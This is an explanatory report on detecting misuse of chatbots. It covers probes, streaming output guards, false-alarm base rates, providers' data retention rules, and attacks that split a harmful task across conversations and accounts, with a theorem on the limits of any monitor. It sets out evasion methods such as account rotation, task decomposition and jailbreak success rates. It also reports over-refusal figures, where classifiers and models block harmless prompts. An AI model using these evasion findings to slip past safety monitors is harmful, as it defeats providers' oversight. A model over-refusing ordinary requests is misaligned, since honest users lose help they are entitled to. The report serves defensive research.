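|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 2% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
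| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

The rolling probe almost solved the problem of prompt length. Training directly on long prompts did too, but cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in a training computer's fast memory.

Multi-turn attacks remain harder to catch. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of them, and the one probe that caught nearly all of them also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The last column is apparently based on only 61 conversations, since every percentage in the paper is a multiple of 1/61, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

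The two kinds of attack test different abilities. In the long prompts, the researchers inserted an openly harmful request into a large amount of code, so the probe needed to find one bad passage. Taking a maximum works well for this, but less well when no passage is bad by itself and the evidence lies in how several fit together. Even the multi-turn attacks in this test ended in openly malicious requests, so they were easier to recognise than the food shop's questions.

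Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Its weighted error was slightly lower than that of Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the results are uncertain enough that Flash alone could have the lower error. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The study also shows that a probe with a weighted average doesn't need to store the conversation. It can keep two running totals for each average, the sum of the weighted scores and the sum of the weights. With each new token, it updates both and divides the first by the second. This makes it practical to run such a probe continuously while a model writes, but the study tested only inputs and left when to stop a reply for later work.

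### Holding a reply or stopping it midway

Chatbots usually show a reply word by word as the model writes it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the choice this creates for an operator. The operator can hold the reply until a guard has checked all of it, which makes the user wait, or show the text immediately and risk displaying something harmful before the guard flags it.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service holds a 500-token reply until it is complete, the user sees nothing for ten seconds, plus the time for the check. TurnGate has this delay, but it can check the whole reply.

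A guard that checks a reply as it appears sees only part of the text. *FreoStream* (2026) says this is why such guards block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some attacks. For example, a chemistry lesson and a dangerous set of instructions may begin with the same paragraph. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) add in *From Judgment to Interference* that developers often train guards on complete replies and then use them on partial ones. To train guards for partial text, they built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with more detailed labels.

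Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was trained from the start to estimate, after every token, whether the complete reply would be harmful. The service stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. A stopped reply does not resume, so one mistaken score is enough to cut off a harmless answer. The exchange classifier also runs while the model writes, but it checks tokens in batches.

*SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a small buffer, checks each sentence when it is complete and releases only the sentences that pass. With 25-token sentences and the same writing speed, the user waits about half a second for the first sentence, plus the time for the check. The guard checks complete sentences and runs less often than one that checks every token, but it still has to check each sentence before the following text is available.

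Cascades make the delay uneven. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that only the small fraction of inputs that reach the second check have to wait for it. If that check is overloaded, the operator has to either make those users wait longer or let their inputs through without it.

The service also has to act promptly on the guard's decision. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues traced one participant's apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards.

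Dharmapurikar and Paxson faced a similar choice with packets that arrive ahead of a missing one. Three reports of out-of-order packets from the receiver prompt the sender to resend the missing packet, so holding them all back would slow the connection. The hardware therefore holds the first two packets and releases all three when the third arrives. If the hardware later has to discard its copies before checking them, it can let the sender retransmit any packets it was still holding, but it has to end the connection if it has already forwarded them.

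Forwarding those packets early is fairly safe because the receiving machine doesn't give the data to a program until the missing piece arrives, and the monitor can still block that piece. A person reading a chatbot's reply, however, can use each word as soon as it appears. Stopping a reply midway can therefore prevent harm that builds up over a long set of instructions, but it comes too late when the harmful part is short. For example, if the food shop's customer asks whether the sauce contains anchovy, the first word of the answer completes the recipe.

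## False alarms, stored conversations and privacy

Anthropic's cascade flagged only about one in two thousand queries on real traffic, but most of the alarms from such a system can still be false. Harmless queries greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate on them can produce more false alarms than true ones. Network security researchers described the same problem in the 1990s.

### The base-rate argument

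Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system's performance. The *base-rate fallacy* is people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a test for it. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

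Let I mean that a log entry belongs to an intrusion, and A that the system raises an alarm about it. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are correct:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)],

where P(A | I) is the recall and P(A | not I) the false-positive rate.

Axelsson's 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the formula to an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users. Each day, its computers write a million log entries and two intrusions leave ten entries each, so P(I) is 20 in a million. If the system detects every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. Cutting recall to 70% lowers this share only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect recall.

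Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms once about half of them were false. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting the device at an even lower rate of false alarms. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, so this part of the argument relies on evidence from other industries.

### A million conversations

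Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 95 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, and a team that spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours to review them all.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
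|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Achieving perfect recall adds five correct alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth removes about 9,000 false ones. The first row uses the false-positive limit from the October benchmark, which is far too loose for a service where people are meant to read every alarm.

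A second check can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and reads only the 10,094 flagged conversations, it flags about 90 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but two guard models that react to the same alarming words will tend to make the same mistakes.

The number of false alarms an operator can accept also depends on what an alarm triggers. A brief delay while another classifier reads the reply barely affects an honest user, but closing the user's account may harm them seriously.

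### False alarms over many turns

The 1% in this example is a rate per conversation. A monitor that gives a verdict on every turn has a new chance to make a mistake each time. If p is the chance of a false alarm on one turn and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5% and 40 turns, this is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

| Turns in the conversation | Chance of a false alarm at 0.5% per turn | Per-turn rate needed to keep that chance at 1% |
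|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 40 | 18% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 63% | 0.005% |

An operator who chooses a threshold from single turns will therefore interrupt many more people than expected. A better method is to run the monitor over a large sample of harmless conversations, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of conversations exceed it. The sample has to resemble real traffic in length, because a threshold chosen on ten-turn chats will flag a larger share of hundred-turn sessions. The operator could raise the threshold as a conversation gets longer, but that would also make it easier for a patient attacker to avoid being flagged.

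False alarms also add up across a user's conversations. Someone who has 50 harmless conversations in a month, each with a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, has nearly a 40% chance of triggering at least one. If a service suspends accounts after a single alarm, its most active users are the most likely to be suspended by mistake.

Real errors aren't independent. Suppose the monitor still flags 0.5% of harmless turns overall, but flags 60% of the turns that come right after a flagged one. Then only about 8% of 40-turn conversations contain a false alarm. The total number of false alarms is the same as it would be with independent errors, so each affected conversation gets more than twice as many on average.

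### Who gets the false alarms

The users in that 8% are likely to be people whose work involves repeated questions about a dangerous subject. A novelist may ask about a poison's symptoms for one chapter and about the police investigation for another. A pharmacology student asks many similar questions over a term, and a clinician may ask them in an afternoon. Security researchers look for flaws and demonstrate them, roughly as an intruder would, before testing the repairs. Although each question is ordinary, a monitor that assesses them together may flag them as a harmful plan.

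TurnGate and the most sensitive Gemini probe had high false-positive rates on harmless technical conversations that resemble attacks, so a specialist may see similar rates.

Most measurements of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, use single prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that the model writes from blocks by the provider's classifiers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Training the model to refuse less would not remove the classifier's blocks, which made up almost three-quarters of the total.

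Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Across the study's whole pool of prompts, some of them harmful, a search for typical opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judgment of the full replies gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against 11.5%, because its refusals began conversationally.

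*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models in longer conversations, using 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Removing the earlier context generally made the models less likely to answer in full. Outright refusals changed little or fell slightly in three models but rose sharply in the fourth, probably because the technical setting had made that model more willing to answer. Earlier turns can therefore show that a suspicious-looking question is harmless, as well as make an innocent one look worse. But the models had at most four previous replies as context, and no separate monitor was adding up evidence, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would stop an honest user after a long series of sensitive questions.

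A false alarm can have severe consequences. OpenAI may just delay a reply while it runs further checks, but if it considers a violation highly certain, it blocks the user's identifier from its models and currently cannot unblock it. OpenAI applies these restrictions to suspicious biology and chemistry, so a false alarm would probably affect someone with a professional or academic interest in those subjects. It has a special access program for beneficial work in the life sciences.

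### How long companies keep conversations

A monitor can follow a single conversation without storing it, because each request normally includes the whole history. But it has to keep some record of earlier conversations to connect them with later ones.

How much text is available for this depends on each company's retention rules. OpenAI's rules for consumers are in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's are in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for organisations. Google's *Abuse monitoring* applies to developers who use the Gemini API, and Google Cloud has its own rules. The table gives the standard terms, without special arrangements.

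| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or legal duties require it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years without identifying details if the user allows training | Text up to two years, classifier scores up to seven |
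| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text up to two years, classifier scores up to seven |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff may review them |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless a classifier detects something suspicious | Prompts up to 90 days |

Anthropic's descriptions of its default API retention policy differ. The newer *API and data retention* describes a default of keeping no conversation content, except for Covered Models, Anthropic's term for its most capable models. These now include Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from version 5 onward. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for Covered Models on every platform that offers them.

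The base-rate problem also affects storage. If a company used the monitor in the example and kept every flagged conversation for two years, 99% of those conversations would be harmless. Real systems may be much more accurate, but people whose innocent questions look dangerous would still have their text stored the longest.

### Zero retention and its exceptions

Some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not keep prompts or replies after answering. OpenAI must approve each customer for this, and it still keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models. It may then keep content encrypted so that its staff cannot read it or, if it needs to investigate a severe risk, keep flagged content that staff can read.

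Anthropic's exemption does not apply to flagged content, which the company may keep for up to two years even under zero retention. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A history of scores takes up little space and could support a running total like the ones in sequential tests. But a monitor can't search the scores for a goal it missed the first time, and in the food shop example, five separate chats would leave only five low scores.

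By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement, but not those on the standard online terms, from human review and from having suspicious prompts logged. Its rules are stricter for two groups of models. For its own "Frontier Models", currently only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity, Google may keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. For Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's recent GPT models, it logs everything for up to 30 days unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

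The same rule applies to Claude Opus 4.7 and later and Claude Sonnet 5 and later, but only when customers use them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals who join the program through Google Cloud therefore accept full logging of work they may have good reason to keep confidential.

### User identifiers

When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the model's provider knows which company sent a request but not which of its users wrote it. The company can add an identifier for the user. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it, and Anthropic has a similar optional field. Both providers ask for an opaque code rather than a name or e-mail address.

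OpenAI suggests a *hash*, a code calculated from data such as the user's e-mail address. The same address always gives the same code, so the provider can link a user's requests without learning the address. This protection is only partial, because the developer can still connect the code to the person, and anyone who knows the method and has a list of likely addresses can calculate their codes and look for a match.

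A developer who leaves out the identifier protects its users' privacy, but all of them could lose access because of one user's behaviour. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning and may cut off the whole organisation, usually after seven days. With identifiers, it can block one user instead.

### What summaries can replace

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and software groups similar conversations. The model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, since a description of a very small group might identify someone.

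For some purposes this is a good substitute for reading transcripts. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with its classifiers' results and found kinds of harmless conversation that the classifiers had flagged, including questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. An operator can use such findings to reduce false alarms without knowing who asked the questions.

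Clio can't replace a conversation monitor, because it describes groups of conversations after they have taken place and doesn't decide whether to release the next reply. The rule that protects privacy can also hide rare misuse. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful and have little in common, many may end up in groups too small for Clio to report. The competitor's questions about the house sauce could be missed because they would join a large group of ordinary allergy questions.

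Clio also needs the conversations as input. It limits what staff read, but someone still has to store the text until the software has processed it.

### The dispute over keeping more

Anthropic's main argument for its 30-day rule is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without a record of normal behavior. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts much of this argument. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, which the company considers insufficient for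 some serious risks.

The argument is sound, because a monitor can't connect records that nobody kept. But in these posts neither company says how many attacks it found through stored conversations, or how many innocent conversations its systems had to keep and examine to find them. With a 30-day limit, a monitor still can't compare today's request with one from two months ago.

Most of the objections come from business customers and privacy advocates. Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that strict rules limit who may read some of their records, and that they must notify clients and change contracts when a new party holds their data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private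 questions.

Attackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them, according to the same article. In 2025, the court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had already erased. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

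European law allows this kind of monitoring within limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. Preventing abuse can count as a legitimate interest, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The company must collect no more data than the purpose requires and keep them no longer than necessary. Replacing names with codes is a safeguard, but the data are still personal for anyone who can link a code back to its owner. The company needs a further justification to process health data, which even the food shop's allergy questions may contain.

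The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A permanent block on an account that someone needs for work might qualify, though one blocked reply hardly would. This is a reason to have a person review alarms that could lead to a permanent block. But the reviewer has to read the conversation, so protecting users from mistaken decisions can reduce their privacy.

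The US health privacy law HIPAA applies to many medical organisations and the companies that process data for them. Under its arrangement for these customers, Anthropic relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't have to delete conversations immediately.

### Storage under the customer's control

Both companies have responded to the objections by keeping the stored text away from their own staff. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic, and the customer's employees receive the alarms. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can use storage that the customer controls, or encrypted storage at OpenAI to which the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alarm but not the text.

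These designs make false alarms harder for the provider to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are useful for clearing them, but here the reviewer works for the customer. This suits a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's password, but it is less reassuring if the customer organisation is itself responsible for the misuse. A customer appealing against OpenAI's decision can choose to share the relevant content, so must weigh confidentiality against the chance of correcting a mistake.

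*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the provider's software still has to decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored. It also criticises both companies for not disclosing what they count as unsafe and for not publishing independent audits. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper on its system. The article adds that neither company had addressed whether a court could order the production of records on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

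## Requests spread over separate conversations and accounts

Stored conversations help a monitor only if it can link the parts of a split request. This is easy within one conversation, but once the user opens another chat or another account, the monitor needs some other way to link them.

### Why conversations have no reliable grouping key

A network monitor groups packets into connections by the addresses and port numbers in each packet. An attacker can't change these partway through a connection, because the receiving machine relies on them too.

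A chat service also has keys for grouping requests, such as the conversation, the account, the payment card and the network address. These show where a request came from, but not who will combine the answers. The user combines them privately, and can do so as easily with answers from five accounts as from one.

Keeping a separate record for each conversation scatters one attacker's requests over several harmless-looking records, but a broader key puts strangers' requests in the same record. If five customers of the food shop each ask about a different allergy, a monitor with one record for the whole shop would report that somebody had obtained the full recipe. The monitor needs to see linked sessions, as Li and colleagues concluded, and this requires some way to identify which sessions to link.

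### Scans from many machines

Network monitors have a similar problem when an intruder scans a site from many machines. Bro and the sequential test of Jung and colleagues both keep a separate tally for each outside machine. If an intruder has 1,000 machines try three addresses each, together they probe 3,000 addresses, but no machine makes the four or five attempts that the sequential test typically needed to detect a scan.

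The monitor can change its key and count failed connections to the whole site, whatever their source. The scan then appears as a jump in the total. The administrator learns that someone is scanning, but not which of the day's visitors took part.

A monitor can detect a scan by adding up failed connections from many sources, because each failure is weak evidence of a scan. But an allergy question gets a normal answer whoever asks it, so adding up the questions mostly measures how many customers have allergies.

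### A benchmark for split tasks

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker and how well a provider can detect it. They argue that a provider has to look across conversations because real misuse is spread across them. One of their examples is a group that applied for remote jobs under false identities. At each stage, from cover letters to interview answers, the group asked a language model for the same help an honest applicant would ask for.

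Their benchmark needed questions that safety-trained models refuse, that strong models without such training can answer, and that weak models get wrong. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing test questions into thousands of more dangerous ones. Only 50 biology questions passed all the filters, and the researchers added 15 on cybersecurity.

In the main test, the attacker was a small open model that did little better than guess on the biology questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would get about a quarter right. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, because it nearly always refused. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting helped much less with o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly.

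The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of permitted questions on similar subjects. When it judged one request at a time, its AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

Finally, they gave the monitor a memory of up to 30 of the most suspicious requests each user had ever sent, which it judged together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. This memory worked better on long runs of harmless requests than one that held only the latest messages, though such runs still caused many more false alarms.

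The memory works only if the provider can trace all the requests to one user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts, but point out that opening accounts takes effort and that rotating between them may look unusual.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

A monitor can also group requests by their content, regardless of which account sent them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested this on attacks in which a weaker model coordinated several GPT-5.2 agents, each with a small part of a hacking exercise. The weaker model solved none of the hard exercises by itself and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught almost every attack split within a single context, but only about 20% of those spread over several contexts.

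The new monitor first scores each request for suspicion. It then converts the request and its context into a vector and compares that vector with the centres of existing clusters, which is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. If no cluster is close enough, the monitor starts a new one. It keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster, and when their combined score passes a threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the latest request.

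The researchers hid the attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. In the table, recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor blocked at least one harmful request. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor for single contexts | Clustering monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% recall, 2.7% false positives | 81% to 87% recall, 2.4% to 3.1% false positives |
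| 100 | 55% recall, 1.5% false positives | 66% recall, 1.5% false positives |

Clustering helped in both cases and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But a real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers who changed accounts often reused versions of the same request, which could be roughly grouped by their similar wording.

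*TwinGate*, by Sun and colleagues, uses no account information. Pieces of one harmful task may have little in common on the surface, so the developers trained an encoder to give them similar vectors. If a new request's vector is close enough to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks it. A second encoder detects repeats of earlier requests so that TwinGate can give them the same verdict as before, which prevents many false alarms about popular questions.

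TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of the harmful tasks in its test, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% of requests. On average, it first blocked a piece between the second and third pieces of a task. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory can hold about six million requests. A service receiving 1,000 requests a second would fill that memory in 100 minutes, so TwinGate merges similar old entries. It worked almost as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic.

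Neither test shows what happens when honest users ask for the same pieces as the attacker. A test of that would need harmless requests that match the harmful ones piece by piece.

### Two explanations for the same traffic

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses matched requests of this kind to work out the best any monitor could do. Bowen Sun, the lead author, also led the work on TwinGate.

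A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account. An *access coalition* is a person or team that can combine all the answers it receives. One coalition may spread its requests over many linkable groups. A linkable group may also include requests from several coalitions, as when colleagues who work separately share a company account.

Suppose three new accounts each send one request, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. The accounts may belong to one attacker, or to three unrelated people who each wanted one answer. If the service receives the same data either way, its monitor has to treat both cases alike. Answering all three requests lets the attacker succeed, but blocking one may refuse someone who wanted only that answer.

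Sun and colleagues prove that nothing the service computes from the requests can reveal who will combine the answers. This includes draft replies, guard scores and the model's activations, so neither a better classifier nor a probe would help in this situation.

### A limit on what any monitor can achieve

The theorem about defence concerns an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, a record of every request and a list of every linkable group. The monitor also identifies exactly which piece of which harmful task each request would supply. It has to allow or block each request before the reply goes out, and it has no information about who combines the answers.

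The formula uses these quantities:

- cₕᵢ is the number of honest requests for piece i of harmful task h. These are the *matched requests*, and there is at least one for every piece.
- dₕ is the smallest cₕᵢ for task h, so it measures honest demand for the task's least-requested piece.
- D is the sum of dₕ over all the harmful tasks the monitor guards against.
- B is the number of matched requests that the monitor blocks, on average, during one attack campaign.

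The lowest attack success rate that the monitor can guarantee for every task is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

The result depends on five assumptions:

- The attacker plans the requests in advance and asks for each piece once.
- Given everything the monitor can observe, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the cₕᵢ + 1 requests for that piece.
- The attacker can't complete the task without all the listed pieces.
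- No request counts towards more than one piece or task.
- The monitor knows which piece of each task has the fewest honest requests, and it can make one random choice for the whole campaign.

The proof is short when there is only one task. Let pᵢ be the chance that the monitor blocks the attacker's request for piece i. The monitor can't distinguish that request from the cᵢ honest ones, so it blocks an average of cᵢpᵢ honest requests for the piece. Since every cᵢ is at least d,

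B ≥ Σ cᵢpᵢ ≥ d Σ pᵢ ≥ d × P(attack fails).

The last step holds because the attack fails only if the monitor blocks at least one piece, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the pᵢ. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − B/d.

A monitor can reach this limit by making one random choice. With probability B/d, it blocks every request for the least-requested piece, and otherwise it blocks nothing. If there are several tasks, the same choice applies to the least-requested piece of each, and the tasks' values of d add up to D.

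### The least-requested ingredient

Suppose the food shop receives 250 honest allergy questions in a week, each in a separate chat. A competitor also asks about every ingredient once, using a new chat each time. The shop is willing to refuse 1% of the honest questions, or 2.5 on average. The table shows how well the attack works if the shop uses all its refusals on one ingredient.

| Ingredient | Honest questions | Attack success with 2.5 honest refusals |
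|---|---|---|
| Soy | 80 | 97% |
| Mustard | 60 | 96% |
| Celery | 50 | 95% |
| Sesame | 50 | 95% |
| Anchovy | 10 | 75% |

Anchovy is the best choice because the fewest customers ask about it. Here D is 10 and B is 2.5, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 2.5/10, or 75%. The shop would refuse all eleven anchovy questions with probability 25% and otherwise answer them all. To stop the competitor for certain, the shop would have to refuse every customer with an anchovy allergy.

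Having more customers would not make the attack less likely to succeed. If every number in the table doubled, the shop could refuse five honest questions at the same 1% rate, but D would be 20 and the attack would still succeed 75% of the time.

The odds do change if the shop can recognise its honest customers. Suppose all ten anchovy questions come from one regular with an account. The shop can refuse the first question from any account it doesn't know, then answer once it recognises the customer. It then refuses at most one honest question, and it stops a competitor who makes a single attempt from a new account.

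Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for a collection of 91 harmful tasks with 11,393 matched requests. Stopping all the attacks means refusing 17.5% of the matched requests if every honest user looks new, but only 0.8%, or one refusal per task, if honest requests for each piece come from a stable, recognisable group. Both figures assume a single attempt, and retries and feedback favour the attacker.

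### Ten policies on the same tasks

The researchers selected the 91 tasks from 500 synthetic programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which they ran only in an isolated test environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole and an uncensored local model could not complete it alone. The commercial service also had to answer each piece separately, and the joined answers had to pass automatic tests. Finally, every piece needed at least ten matched requests that were harmless in context and whose answers passed the same tests as the attacker's.

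Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, including no defence. Each could refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They set the thresholds on separate tasks, then measured the results on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 others from families new to the monitors. The table gives attack success after one attempt. All ten policies met the limit on unrelated requests.

| Policy | Attack success, 21 tasks | Matched requests refused | Attack success, 23 new tasks | Matched requests refused |
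|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
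| Ledger written by a language model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger based on similar known requests | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger for the whole service | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within the limits brought attack success below 97.6% on the 21 tasks or 99.0% on the new ones. The researchers gave the exact ledger an unfair advantage by specifying which piece each request would supply. It stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it refused nobody, but an attacker with new identities always succeeded.

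The researchers also varied the thresholds on the new tasks, which gave 1,381 settings that blocked at least one matched request. At the median setting, a monitor was only 1.03 times as likely to block an attacker's request as a matched one, so it was blocking requests based on their content and could barely distinguish the attacker from other people.

The results for the individual monitors are weaker evidence than the theorem. Four of them, including the clustering monitor, used a small judge with two billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests began with more than 400 characters of background text, so these judges seldom received the actual question. A stronger judge with the full text might do better, but under the theorem's assumptions it still could not bring attack success below about 94% if the monitor refuses 1% of the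 11,393 matched requests.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem matters most when the attacker's requests look exactly like honest ones. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the researchers guaranteed this by keeping the traffic fixed and repeatedly changing which request counted as the attacker's.

Real attackers often leave clues. The testers in the clustering study reused similar requests after changing accounts. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Even a modest clue could make a large difference. If a clue made the food shop four times as likely to block the competitor's anchovy question as an honest one, the same 2.5 refusals of honest questions would be enough to stop the attack every time.

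The theorem also assumes that creating a new identity takes no money or effort. In practice, an attacker may need a phone number, a payment card or an identity document for each account. But the tasks in the experiment had only two to six pieces, so an attacker who makes one attempt needs at most six accounts. A small charge for each account would hinder a campaign that needs hundreds of accounts more than it would hinder a single attempt.

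Nobody has measured D for a real service. Language models wrote the matched requests, and the researchers left out tasks with too few of them. If honest users never ask for one of the pieces, a monitor can block it without affecting them. The theorem is therefore most discouraging for tasks made entirely of common pieces, and it's unclear how many of the most dangerous tasks consist only of common pieces.

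The tasks were synthetic, all involved programming, and relied on one company's models in July 2026. They also had no pieces in common. When Sun and colleagues recalculated with 80% of the pieces shared between tasks, stopping every attack meant refusing 13.4% of matched requests instead of 17.5%, because one refusal could disrupt several tasks.

An operator may also disagree with the 1% limit, which applies only to matched requests. In one simulation, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. The exact ledger refused about a quarter of them, or roughly 0.016% of all harmless requests. Many companies would accept that rate, but every refusal would affect someone with an honest need for a sensitive piece, like the customers with an anchovy allergy.

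### Verified access

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs information or control that the requests can't provide. They suggest reliable identification of users, a cost for new accounts, and control over how people use the answers.

AI companies already use identity checks in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Professionals who pass a check can use its most capable models with fewer blocks, at one of three access levels.

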